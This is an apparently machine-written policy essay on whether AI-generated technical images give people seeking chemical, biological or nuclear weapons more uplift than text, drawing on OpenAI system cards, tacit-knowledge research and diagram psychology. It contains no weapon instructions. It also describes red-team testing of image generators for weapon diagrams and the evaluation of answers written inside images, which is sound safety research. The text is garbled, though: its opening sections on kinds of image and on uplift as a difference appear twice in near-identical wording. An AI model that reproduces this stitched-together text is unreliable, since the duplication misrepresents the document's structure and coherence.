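# Whether images of weapon construction give meaningful uplift beyond text to people seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons

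## What counts as an instructional image and what counts as uplift

An instructional image is a diagram, photograph sequence or infographic meant to show how to make or do something, like those in furniture leaflets and surgical textbooks. A long-standing worry in weapons control is that such images might give someone trying to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon more help than written instructions alone. This worry has become more practical because AI image generators now draw labelled diagrams on request.

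In April 2026, OpenAI released an image generator that can render dense text and search the web before creating an image. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's account of the model's tests, risks and safeguards, describes a bioweapons expert's finding that test images were, "in limited cases", accurate enough to potentially give a novice uplift. A novice is a person without training or hands-on experience in the relevant field. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that is due to a given source of help. The expert was judging accuracy, but an accurate image gives uplift only if the person would have been less likely to succeed without it.

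### Kinds of image

A pendulum clock can serve as a harmless stand-in for a weapon. A photograph of the finished clock shows the case and the dial, and a would-be clockmaker learns little from it beyond the clock's rough size. Most pictures of weapons in newspapers and museums likewise show only the outside. A schematic shows the parts and how they connect, such as which wheel drives which. Schematics are idealised on purpose, so one can have every connection right and still leave out the sizes, the materials and the order of work. A step-by-step graphic supplies the order, but one wrong panel can spoil everything after it.

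A photograph of a clockmaker at work records details that the clockmaker never thought to write down, which gives it a possible link to tacit knowledge (practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into documents). A photorealistic AI-generated image has no such link by default, because it doesn't record a real event. The tool, hand position and half-built mechanism it shows may never have existed.

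A picture of written instructions is an image file, but a reader who succeeds with it has relied on text. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI tested a later image generator in roughly this format. The company took tests built for language models, had the generator write its reasoning and final answer inside a picture, and graded only the answer. This is a sensible way to test whether an image generator can convey the information a language model can give, but it doesn't show whether a drawing would help anyone more than the same answer in plain text.

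Machine-readable design files are a separate category. A file for cutting a gear can be displayed as a picture, but it is useful because it gives the cutting machine the gear's dimensions, and the user doesn't need to understand the shape. Evidence that such files help people build things is therefore weak evidence about whether diagrams do.

How an image reaches the person also matters. Image output is a picture that an AI system generates for the user. Image input is a picture that the user gives the system to interpret or edit, as when a clockmaker photographs a jammed mechanism and asks what is wrong. The reply may be entirely in words, in which case the gain comes from the system's ability to read the photograph rather than from a new picture. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) used a broader system of this kind, with video, voice and text.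 Anyone with a search engine can find pictures already on the web without an AI system.

### Uplift is a difference

For images, the quantity of interest is

P(success with text and images) − P(success with text alone)

where both probabilities concern the same person attempting the same task. The second term is the baseline, meaning what that person could do without the help in question.

The uplift attributed to diagrams depends on the baseline, and it is easy to use the wrong one. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a novice completes some task 2% of the time with no help, 10% with good written instructions, and 11% with those instructions plus diagrams. The illustrated package adds 9 percentage points over no help, but 8 of them come from the text. The 9-point figure is the right one for deciding whether the whole package is dangerous, but a decision about blocking the diagrams when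 the text is available anyway should rest on the 1 point they add.

"Text alone" is ambiguous because a person doing ordinary web research will also see pictures. An experiment that removes every picture measures how much pictures help in general, while one that leaves the web intact measures how much AI-made pictures add to those people can already find. I expect the second effect to be smaller in most fields with a well-illustrated literature.

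## What counts as an instructional image and what counts as uplift

An instructional image is a diagram, photograph sequence or infographic meant to show how to make or do something, like those in furniture leaflets and surgical textbooks. People in weapons control have long worried that such images might give someone trying to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon more help than written instructions alone. AI has made this worry more practical, because image generators now draw labelled diagrams on request.

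In April 2026 OpenAI released an image generator that can render dense text and search the web before it draws. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's account of the model's tests, risks and safeguards, reports that a bioweapons expert found test images "in limited cases" accurate enough to potentially give a novice uplift. A novice is a person without training or hands-on experience in the relevant field, and uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task due to a given source of help. The expert was judging accuracy, but an accurate image gives uplift only if the person would have done worse without it.

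### Kinds of image

A pendulum clock is a harmless example. A photograph of the finished clock shows the case and dial, from which a would-be clockmaker learns little beyond its rough size. Most pictures of weapons in newspapers and museums likewise show only the outside. A schematic shows the parts and how they connect, such as which wheel drives which. Schematics are deliberately simplified, so one can show every connection correctly and still omit the sizes, the materials and the order of work. A step-by-step graphic supplies the order, but an error in one panel can spoil every step after it.

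A photograph of a clockmaker at work includes details that the clockmaker never thought to write down, so it may capture some tacit knowledge (practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into documents). An AI-made picture in the style of a photograph doesn't record real work, so the tool, hand position and half-built mechanism it shows may never have existed.

A page of written instructions saved as a picture is an image file, but a reader who succeeds with it has succeeded using text. OpenAI used roughly this format to test a later image generator. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company took tests built for language models, had the generator write its reasoning and final answer inside a picture, and graded only the answer. This is a sensible way to find out whether an image generator can convey the same information as a language model, but it doesn't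 show whether a drawing would have helped anyone more than the same answer in plain text.

Machine-readable design files are a separate category. A file that directs a cutting machine to shape a gear can be displayed as a picture, but it is useful because it gives the machine the dimensions, and the user need not understand the shape. Evidence that such files help people build things is therefore poor evidence about whether diagrams do.

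How an image reaches the person also matters. Image output is a picture that an AI system generates for the user. Image input is a picture that the user gives the system to interpret or edit, as when a clockmaker photographs a jammed mechanism and asks what is wrong. If the reply is entirely in words, the person gains from the system's ability to read the photograph, not from seeing a new picture. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes work with a broader system of this kind, which handled video, voice and text. Pictures already on the web can be found with a search engine, without an AI system.

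### Uplift as a difference

For images, the quantity of interest is

P(success with text and images) − P(success with text alone)

where both probabilities concern the same person attempting the same task. The second term is the baseline, meaning what that person could do without the help in question.

The right baseline for measuring uplift depends on the decision being made. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a novice completes some task 2% of the time with no help, 10% of the time with good written instructions, and 11% of the time with those instructions plus diagrams. Together, the text and diagrams raise the success rate by 9 percentage points over no help, and 8 of those points come from the text. The 9-point figure is the right one for deciding whether the whole package is dangerous, but if the text is available anyway, a decision about blocking the diagrams depends on the 1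 point they add.

"Text alone" is ambiguous because people doing ordinary web research also see pictures. An experiment that removes every picture measures how much pictures help in general, while one that leaves the web intact measures how much AI-made pictures add to those people can already find, which is probably less.

Most work on AI misuse compares people using a model with people who can still use the web. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define uplift as the marginal advantage that a determined user gains from a model over open documents, search engines and ordinary software. They want the control group to keep web search because removing it would artificially lower unassisted performance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, takes a similar position in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*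 (2025), which says that a model adds no marginal risk if it is only about as effective as existing tools. Isolating the effect of images would require giving both groups the same AI system, with image output switched off for one of them.

It is hard to keep AI out of a baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that AI-written material has spread across the web, so even a "no AI" control group may be exposed to AI.

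Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to measure uplift as a ratio, dividing performance with AI by performance without it, rather than as a difference. The diagrams in the example above have a ratio of 1.1. Ratios make it easier to compare tasks with different scales, but they are hard to interpret when performance without AI is near zero. Going from one success in a million to five in a million is a fivefold uplift, and going from zero to anything is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues take an infinite ratio as a sign that the system has made a previously incapable person capable. A difference can make uplift look too small, since a rise from 0.01% to 0.05% seems negligible even where one success would do enormous harm, so a study should ideally give both measures.

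Organisations also use "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research organisation RAND has used it for any improvement in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI safety institute for help to bad actors specifically, and OpenAI for changes between model versions. A claim of "uplift" is hard to interpret without knowing who received the help, with what task, and compared with what.

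### A five-step example

Making anything complicated takes several steps, and a picture usually helps with only one or two of them. Suppose a task has five necessary steps, and a novice working from text has a 50% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the novice's chance of finishing the task is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If a picture raises the chance of completing one step from 50% to 80%, the chance of finishing becomes 0.8 × 0.5⁴, or 5.0%, a gain of 1.9 percentage points.

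The gain in the overall chance of success equals the improvement at the step the picture helps with, multiplied by the chance of completing all the other steps. If any other step is impossible for this person, say because a material is out of reach, the gain is zero however good the picture is. If the chance of success at each of the other four steps is 90% instead of 50%, the same picture raises the total from 32.8% to 52.5%, about ten times the gain in percentage points. A picture can therefore help someone who already manages everything else far more than it helps the novice, who is the focus of most of the discussion.

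Pictures might also help a little at many steps. Raising all five steps from 50% to 60% gives a 7.8% chance of completing all five, which is higher than the chance after the large improvement at a single step. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper on a biological AI model, cites a 2020 study by Sandberg and Nelson for this general point. Their proof assumes that events and actors follow a power law, which the arithmetic above does not require.

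The probabilities of passing each step can be multiplied even if the steps are not independent, as long as each figure is the chance of passing a step given success at all the earlier ones. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same product for cyberattacks in which every phase must succeed, and note that it is the chain rule of probability. Errors arise when one changes a single figure and assumes that the others stay the same, or multiplies averages taken over very different people.

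If a population is split into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance of success at each of five steps and the other with a 10% chance, the average at each step is still 50%, but 29.5% of the population finishes, nearly all of them from the stronger group. Suppose a picture then raises the weaker group's chance to 70% at one step and doesn't help the stronger group. The average at that step rises to 80%, the same rise as before, but the share of people who finish rises by only about 0.003 percentage points, because the weaker group still has a 10% chance at each of the other steps.

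Steps can also affect one another. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) concedes that pass-or-fail models miss how the quality of an attacker's work on an early step affects later ones. In the five-step task, a clear picture might raise the chance of success to 80% at the step it shows and 60% at the next, for an overall chance of 6.0%. A plausible but wrong picture might also raise the chance to 80% at its own step but lower it to 30% at the next, for an overall chance of 3.0%, slightly worse than with text alone.

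Within a step, the gain from adding a picture to text also depends on how much their failures overlap. Suppose people complete the step 50% of the time with text alone and 60% of the time with the picture alone. If the two fail for unrelated reasons, people with both succeed 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 80%, of the time. If everyone who fails with the picture would also have failed with the text, having both gives only 60%. The result is likely to be nearer 60% when the diagram was drawn from the same incomplete source as the text.

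Nobody has reliable real values to replace these invented ones. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical risk threshold for biology and concluded that the public evidence was insufficient.

### What developers mean by "meaningful"

AI companies also mostly avoid numbers in their thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that the companies all define their thresholds by "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and that this ambiguity leaves each developer to use its own judgement.

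OpenAI's High level for biology bears most directly on images because OpenAI has applied it to an image generator. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) defines a model as High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", which is slightly more than a complete beginner would have. A High model needs robust safeguards before release. The level above, Critical, covers models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete every step of making a threat without human intervention when connected to equipment.

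The word "counterfactual" in the definition of High means that assistance is measured against a baseline, but that baseline is what was available in 2021, which excludes today's chatbots. An image generator could therefore meet the definition because of the text in its images, even if the images add nothing to what a chatbot already writes. This makes the threshold a poor test of whether images add uplift beyond text, though it is a reasonable test of whether a product needs safeguards.

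The Frontier Model Forum points out that if the baseline moves forward with the available tools, each new model may look like a small addition while the absolute level of help keeps rising. Fixing the year avoids this, but as time passes, the baseline reflects less of what a real person could use. Other developers chose different baselines. In the Forum's table of May 2025, Anthropic's is the online resources of 2023, and Amazon's is whatever research and tools are publicly available.

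A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, gives some indication of how much help OpenAI considers meaningful. Its example for the tier that repeats the High wording is information comparable to talking with a specialist, hard for a non-specialist to find online or in manuals, and good enough for successful troubleshooting. The examples for the tier below include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. On this reading, a step-by-step graphic would not reach High merely by being correct.

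OpenAI set its safeguards for Images 2.0 as if the model were High. It found that neither version of Images 2.5 crossed the High threshold, but kept those safeguards as a precaution. The framework's wording may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

### What limits a maker

The step likely to be impossible differs among the three classes of weapon. For nuclear weapons, it is getting the material. OpenAI lists fissile material and specialised equipment as physical barriers, in addition to extensive, classified expertise, and its Preparedness Framework treats nuclear risk as a subject for research rather than a category with High and Critical levels. Chemical weapons also depend heavily on materials, which a maker needs in quantity and governments partly control, as well as on equipment and the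 skill to work safely. For biological weapons, quantity is less of an obstacle because living agents multiply, and more of the difficulty lies in laboratory skill. However, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* calls access to laboratories and sensitive materials a barrier, though not an absolute one. Images cannot supply material or equipment and could at most improve how someone uses them, so their value is hardest to dismiss on general grounds for biological weapons.

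## Three views on whether images add anything to text

Images cannot supply material or equipment, so the dispute is over how much they help someone use them. One view is that they help very little, because people learn the decisive skills through practice and no document contains them. A second is that an image can get a novice past points where text fails. Proponents of a third view would screen images now, before that dispute is settled. Writers on weapons rarely separate images from other documents, so the best versions of these views draw on other research, mainly the sociology of weapons laboratories and the psychology of diagrams.

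### Images add little, because skill is the limit

Sceptics argue that making a weapon takes practical skill as well as material and equipment. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which documents can't convey, and this applies to images as well as text. If that skill is necessary, adding images to text would barely change the chance of success.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drew on the historical record and designers' recollections. They concluded that if design work stopped and the experienced designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. The textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted the weapon back would have to do something like inventing it again. They call what textbooks hold explicit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes a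 definition of explicit knowledge as whatever people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, gives the example of someone with plenty of book knowledge who attempts a delicate experiment from written instructions, fails at first and learns slowly, if at all. Soviet designers had a spy's sketch, measurements and detailed description of the American bomb, but still needed four years to build their own, partly because they had to produce the plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at the two main American weapons laboratories, who insisted that they still needed human judgement even with simulation programs, some of them a million lines long. These programs contain far more explicit knowledge than any diagram, so a diagram is unlikely to remove the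 need for judgement.

This evidence comes mostly from states building sophisticated weapons. Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that their findings don't rule out people building a crude device fairly quickly if they are willing to take short cuts. Those people would still need fissile material. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives an incomplete list of what a nation needs to become a nuclear-armed state. The list includes enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, physicists, money and a test site, but no documents.

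For biological weapons, the argument depends more on skill. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and concluded that knowledge was the main barrier. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she argues that even the right information and expertise do not guarantee success, because a programme's management and organisation affect whether people can use what they know. Secrecy makes this worse by restricting who can talk to whom. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, she says that laboratory workers use sight and other senses to judge whether work is going well, often cannot explain what they are judging, and pass the skill on over months of working side by side. She also mentions a Soviet institute that could not reproduce another institute's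 weapon from detailed documents until the people who wrote them came to help.

Others apply the same reasoning to new technology. According to George Mason University (2024), Ouagrham-Gormley's view is that AI does not overcome the barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that assessments of AI overestimate explicit knowledge and underestimate the work of joining up the stages of a programme. Patel reports that Kathleen Vogel, a biochemist and social scientist, made a related criticism in a 2013 talk, saying that threat analysts concentrate on codified knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge a maker also needs.

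One of the examples Ouagrham-Gormley gave Hear This Idea comes from laser research. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire quality that Western scientists could not match and suspected were made up. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union broke up, a Soviet scientist visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts how he ran the thread behind his ear to coat it with skin oil instead of animal grease. The British group then experimented for about a year before getting equally good results.

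A photograph of the visitor with the thread behind his ear would have revealed the trick, but so would one written sentence. It isn't clear that either would have saved the British scientists their year of practice, since they needed it even after watching a live demonstration. The story supports the claim that documents leave out skill, but it also shows that some tacit knowledge is merely unrecorded and that a camera can record it well.

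The argument applies better to some pictures than to others. MacKenzie and Spinardi do mention drawings, describing tacit knowledge as embodied in people ["rather than words, equations, or diagrams"]. But their evidence concerns documents in general, where drawings and prose usually appear together, so the claim that pictures add nothing to prose is an inference from it. The inference is fairly safe for a schematic, which is a drawing of explicit knowledge. It is weaker for a photograph or film of someone at work, and weakest for an AI system that comments on the user's own photographs, because such a system is more like a colleague of uncertain competence than a document.

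If experts judge their work partly by eye, as Ouagrham-Gormley says, pictures ought to be a good way to teach that judgement. She answers that seeing a technique is different from performing it, and that people who copy what they have watched often fail at first, partly because they cannot see how much pressure to use. She also doubted that anyone could build a device, imagined by her interviewer, that would look at a user's work and assess whether it was going well. Her point about pressure is convincing, but her doubt about the device is a forecast that laboratory trials can test. Revill and Jefferson (2014) already argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, which suggests that the limit is not fixed.

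Past programmes also show only that documents were not enough, so a better document might still help somewhat. Ouagrham-Gormley does not claim otherwise. She distinguishes complete beginners from trained biologists and former weapons scientists, whose learning curves are shorter, and she does not rule out that someone will use AI to make a weapon. She objects that commentators jump from no effect to total effect whenever a technology appears, when they should ask whether it helps by nothing, half a percent or 10%, which she agrees would be a lot. Her position fairly extends to the claim that images add little, but not to the claim that they add nothing.

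### Images add capability, because readers can use them more easily

The best argument for images is that they may help readers understand information they would miss in a document's text, whereas the tacit-knowledge argument concerns information that documents leave out.

*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) distinguishes two ways a diagram and a text can be equivalent. They are informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, anything that is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. A diagram and a text can therefore contain the same information but differ in how easily a reader can draw inferences from it. *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024), a philosophical study, compares this to data that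 a computer can store in several ways, some better suited to a particular kind of processing.

The case for images also requires that novices sometimes fail because they cannot work out what the text implies, and that a picture makes the relations they miss obvious. If both are true, a diagram can raise a novice's chance of success without containing any new facts.

Larkin and Simon illustrate the mechanism with a pulley problem. A weight hangs from the left end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the right end of that rope helps to hold up a second weight. Pulley A hangs from the left end of another rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and pulley C is attached to the second weight. The task is to find the ratio of the second weight to the first when the system balances.

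Larkin and Simon report that everyone they observed reached for a pencil to solve this problem. With a sketch, a reader can solve it by moving from one pulley to the next. If the first weight is 1, its rope pulls down with a force of 1 on each side of pulley A, so the rope holding pulley A carries 2. That rope lifts pulley C from both sides, which gives 4. Adding the 1 from the right end of the first rope gives a second weight of 5. The sketch shows the facts needed for each step next to each other, whereas a reader of the paragraph has to go back to its opening for the last step.

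Larkin and Simon made the comparison precise by describing problem solvers as sets of rules. A solver searches for the facts that a rule needs, recognises that they fit, and draws the inference. In their second example, a geometry proof, a rule needs about ten facts. Finding each one separately in the list takes 24 checks on average, or about 240 for all ten. On the diagram, the ten facts lie at one or two locations, so finding them takes 24 to 48 checks.

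They thought the reduced effort of recognition mattered even more. When a line crosses two parallel lines, it makes eight angles, which the text of a problem may never mention. A reader sees them at once in a drawing but has to construct them from sentences. The drawing didn't make the inferences easier, since the proof took four of them either way.

These are counts of the operations a model performs on paper problems with fixed rules. They give a good reason to expect diagrams to help, but they do not measure how well people make things.

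The theory best supports the claim that pictures help convey spatial layout, its main subject. It gives less reason to prefer pictures for showing the order of work, because Larkin and Simon note that text can preserve sequence, and a numbered list does so about as well as a row of panels. Pictures can also show what a correct result looks like. A photograph of a loaf contains information that the words "golden brown" leave out, so it adds facts as well as making them easier to find. An AI-generated picture does not record a real loaf, so the facts it adds may be wrong.

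Larkin and Simon themselves raise the main objection, that diagrams are useful only to people who know how to draw inferences from them. A chess expert sees an open file, a column of empty squares running towards the opponent, where a beginner may see only separate empty squares. Physics students who have not learned to reason from diagrams find them largely useless, and novices who draw their own force diagrams often put a force on the wrong object. Images might therefore be least useful to the people policymakers worry they will help.

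The most skilled people may not gain much from images either, because someone who can draw the right sketch from the text has little use for a ready-made one. Larkin and Simon deliberately exclude that possibility by asking how hard the problem is without translating it into another form. Images should most help people of intermediate skill, who can read a diagram that they could not have drawn.

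Defenders of images can reply that this middle group is large. Nobody needs training to see that one shelf sits above another, and Larkin and Simon treat such perceptual inferences as nearly effortless, which is why wordless furniture leaflets work. Readers do need training to understand a diagram's conventions, such as its symbols and the omission of parts the engineer thought too obvious to draw. The size of the group therefore depends on the kind of drawing. Scaife and Rogers suggest in *External Cognition* that the variety of pictures, from maps to animations and virtual reality, is part of why researchers struggle to explain how pictures help. They quote an earlier remark that many studies show pictures improve people's understanding of text, yet nobody has a clear idea of the mental processes responsible.

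The tacit-knowledge argument and Larkin and Simon's argument can both be true. Sceptics and defenders of images disagree about how often novices fail because they misunderstand the instructions and how often because they lack the manual skill. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 novices attempt a step from text alone and 50 fail, 10 from misunderstanding and 40 from lack of skill. A picture that cleared up every misunderstanding but did nothing for skill would raise the number of successes from 50 to at most 60. If 40 of the failures were misunderstandings, the limit would be 90.

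### Screening before the answer is known

Supporters of a precautionary approach accept that this question is open. They argue that AI companies should screen images now, and relax the rules if the danger turns out to be negligible, because nobody can currently rule out that images give some uplift, a successful attack could do enormous harm, and the companies can afford the screening. In their view, companies that wait for proof accept the risk for as long as the research takes.

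A rough sum shows how much work each premise does. Let q be the probability that images add any uplift, d the increase in the yearly chance of a catastrophe if they do, s the share of that increase that screening would prevent, and H the harm from the catastrophe. Screening is worth its yearly cost C if

q × d × s × H > C

With invented values of 10% for q, one in 100,000 for d, 50% for s and $1 trillion for H, the left side comes to $500,000 a year. For someone who puts q at 1%, it is $50,000. The factual dispute still matters when H is very large, because evidence for the tacit-knowledge argument lowers both q and d.

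The harm from blocking images is hard to estimate because it includes the loss to legitimate users. A filter cannot detect what someone will do with a picture, and lecturers in public health, chemistry and military history have good reasons to want pictures of dangerous things. Blocking those pictures makes teaching worse and slows some research. NC State's account of Vogel's work on synthetic biology (the design of new biological components) describes a long-running policy debate over how to protect the public without stifling science. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative* argues that policy should prioritise disrupting the acquisition of expertise over regulating new technology by default. Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that mischaracterising the threat also diverts money and attention from more likely dangers, including natural outbreaks.

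Screening is most useful for images that are hard to find elsewhere, and blocking those is a real loss to honest researchers. If a lecturer can use a textbook figure instead, so can an attacker, and blocking that figure achieves little. Screening can limit the loss by being narrow, since few lessons need a workable illustration of how to make a weapon rather than one that explains what the weapon does or how a disease spreads. Blocking too much is also easier to correct than blocking too little, because a company can loosen an overly strict filter but cannot recall a drawing that people have already copied.

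This is a reasonable case for narrow screening, but it depends on numbers nobody has. Another argument for screening can be made without most of them.

### Extra uplift and an unscreened channel

A picture can contain the same written instructions that a chatbot would refuse to give. Whether pictures add anything for someone who already has the text is therefore a separate question from whether an unscreened image generator gives people text they would not otherwise have had.

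The novice in the earlier example succeeds 2% of the time with no help, 10% with good written instructions and 11% with instructions and diagrams. If the chatbot refuses to provide the instructions and the novice cannot get them elsewhere, but an unscreened image generator will write them into a picture, the novice's chance rises from 2% to 10% even if the generator draws no diagrams. Those 8 points are uplift from the image channel, but they come entirely from text, so none of them are extra uplift from images. If diagrams add nothing, the chance of success with instructions and diagrams falls from 11% to 10%, and the case for screening the image channel hardly changes.

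Someone who doubts that images add anything to text can still support screening them, because the reason for a company to refuse certain instructions as text also applies when they appear inside an image. This assumes that refusing the text does some good. If the same instructions are easy to find online, or if no written instructions would help because the user lacks the skill, refusing them protects little in either format. The tacit-knowledge argument, if accepted, therefore counts against screening text as much as against screening images.

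The distinction also affects how strict the screening should be. To close the gap between text and images, a company needs to apply its text policy to whatever an image conveys. Extra uplift from images would justify a stricter rule, under which the company refuses to draw some things it is willing to describe in words. Only the stricter rule needs evidence that a drawing helps more than a description.

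### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts that researchers could establish with harmless tasks, historical records or product data.

- Why novices fail. Observers could watch people attempt an unfamiliar task from text and record how many misread the instructions and how many understood them but lacked the skill. This would put a limit on what pictures could add.
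- Who can read a diagram that they could not have drawn. Trials could compare complete beginners with people who have some technical training, using different types of picture, since Larkin and Simon's theory gives reason to expect different results.
- Whether generated images are right, including in details that the user's text does not mention.
- Whether an AI system that sees the user's work can pass on some of the judgement that Ouagrham-Gormley expects to remain with people. Better studies of ordinary laboratory work would help here, because Vogel's paper, by NC State's account, found significant gaps in what anyone understands about the practical side of synthetic biology.
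- What drawings contributed to past programmes once one subtracts the written material and the people who came with them.
- How many legitimate requests a filter blocks for each dangerous one it stops, and whether those users can get what they need some other way.

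## Whether AI-made technical diagrams are accurate enough to follow

A drawing usually has to show details that a written instruction can leave out. "Fit the wheel to the back plate" doesn't specify which way the wheel faces, how thick it is or how close it sits to its neighbour, but a drawing of the wheel in place has to show all three. When an AI image generator makes the drawing, it fills in those details. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) notes, while discussing how the generator portrays people, that generated images typically contain many details that the prompt doesn't specify. A diagram can therefore contain errors in details that the text behind it left out, and a novice has no easy way to tell which details came from a reliable source.

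The more details a builder relies on in a drawing, the more accurate the generator has to be on each one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 details matter and the generator gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, only 36% of its drawings will be entirely right. At 99% per detail, 82% will be. A small improvement in accuracy per detail can therefore turn a generator that seldom produces a usable diagram into one that usually does. Real errors probably cluster, because a generator that gets a mechanism wrong will tend to misplace several parts at once. With clustering, more drawings would be entirely right at the same average accuracy per detail.

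In the tests that follow, the testers looked at images, graded answers or chose between pairs of pictures, but nobody built anything from a generated image. The results are therefore evidence of whether a diagram is correct, and only indirect evidence of whether anyone could work from it.

### From DALL·E 3 to 4o image generation

Before releasing the image generator DALL·E 3 in October 2023, OpenAI had red teamers (testers who deliberately try to obtain harmful output) ask it for diagrams and visual instructions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that they found "minimal risk", which OpenAI attributed to inaccurate images, refusals, and the materials and equipment a maker would still need. The testers found errors in every science they tried (chemistry, biology and physics), and OpenAI concluded that the model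 was "unfit and incapable" for such uses.

The card has no count of requests, refusals or errors. Testers also couldn't check the accuracy of pictures that the system refused to draw, and those may have been the ones that mattered most. Even so, errors in every subject are a fairly strong sign that DALL·E 3 couldn't draw dependable technical diagrams.

That fits how DALL·E 3 worked. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture that matches a description. OpenAI trained it on images and their captions, which teaches a model what diagrams look like but not necessarily why each part is where it is. In ChatGPT, the language model GPT-4 wrote detailed prompts for DALL·E 3, so GPT-4's knowledge of a subject could reach the picture only through a written description.

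OpenAI removed much of that separation in March 2025 with 4o image generation. The generator is part of the language model GPT-4o and is autoregressive, meaning that it builds its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. OpenAI said that it could use everything the model had learned and could reliably put text into pictures. The company also wrote that without safety controls the generator could "provide schematics and instructions for making weapons", and it described the risk from instructional diagrams as distinct from that of earlier models.

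However, OpenAI ran no new Preparedness Framework tests for the launch. A footnote in the addendum refers to its earlier evaluations of GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* reports that three of the four risk categories scored low in those evaluations and the fourth, persuasion, scored borderline medium. OpenAI did test the new generator with requests for illicit instructions, but it was checking whether the safeguards blocked prohibited images, not whether the images were accurate.

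The older evaluations were a defensible measure of the image generator's knowledge, because the generator is part of GPT-4o and presumably has about the same knowledge. Relying on them is harder to defend for diagrams. If the risk from diagrams was distinct from that of earlier models, the natural response would have been to test the diagrams, and the addendum doesn't include such a test.

### The expert review of Images 2.0

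OpenAI ran such a test on its next major image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes prompts designed to elicit images, such as infographics, that could help a novice create dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert reviewed the images and found that "in limited cases" they were accurate enough to potentially help.

The expert review in OpenAI's card is the most direct published evidence on whether weapon-related diagrams are accurate, because someone who knew the subject judged the images as instructions. But the evidence is very thin. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, the number of images or the number that worried the expert, so "limited cases" could mean two images in a thousand or one in five. The card mentions a set of 772 images, but OpenAI used that set to test its safety monitor, so it can't serve as the denominator. OpenAI also doesn't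 describe how the expert decided, and there is no second opinion to compare.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether the generator was in its thinking mode, which can search the web before drawing. The finding is less striking if the facts in the worrying images came from search, because a person may have been able to find the same pages without AI.

The most important limitation for comparing images with text is that OpenAI doesn't report asking the expert whether a plain paragraph with the same information would have helped a novice as much. An infographic made up mainly of accurate writing, with a few decorative arrows, could have passed the review. The expert judged the whole image, including its words, so the review doesn't show how much the drawing itself contributed.

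There is a further difficulty in moving from an expert's judgement to a novice's chances. The expert can pick the accurate images out of the pile, whereas a novice who generates the same pile gets the good and the bad together. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a novice has a 10% chance of completing a task from text, that an accurate picture raises this to 15%, and that an inaccurate one lowers it to 9%. If one picture in ten is accurate, the average effect is

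0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4 percentage points

and the novice would do slightly better without pictures. The pictures begin to help on average once more than one in six is accurate. Someone with enough background to reject most of the bad ones would benefit much sooner. This is another reason to expect the largest gains among people of intermediate skill, who also came out ahead in Larkin and Simon's account of who can use a diagram.

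OpenAI's decision to apply High-level safeguards was still reasonable, because finding that some images met the standard was enough to justify precautions. But estimating uplift requires knowing how often images meet it, and the April card doesn't report that rate.

### Written questions answered inside an image

OpenAI switched to the method described earlier for ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026. The model answers a language-model test inside an image, with a visible scratchpad for its reasoning, and graders mark only the final answer. The tests covered biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI reports that neither version of the model, Sunburst or Flare, crossed the High threshold in either field.

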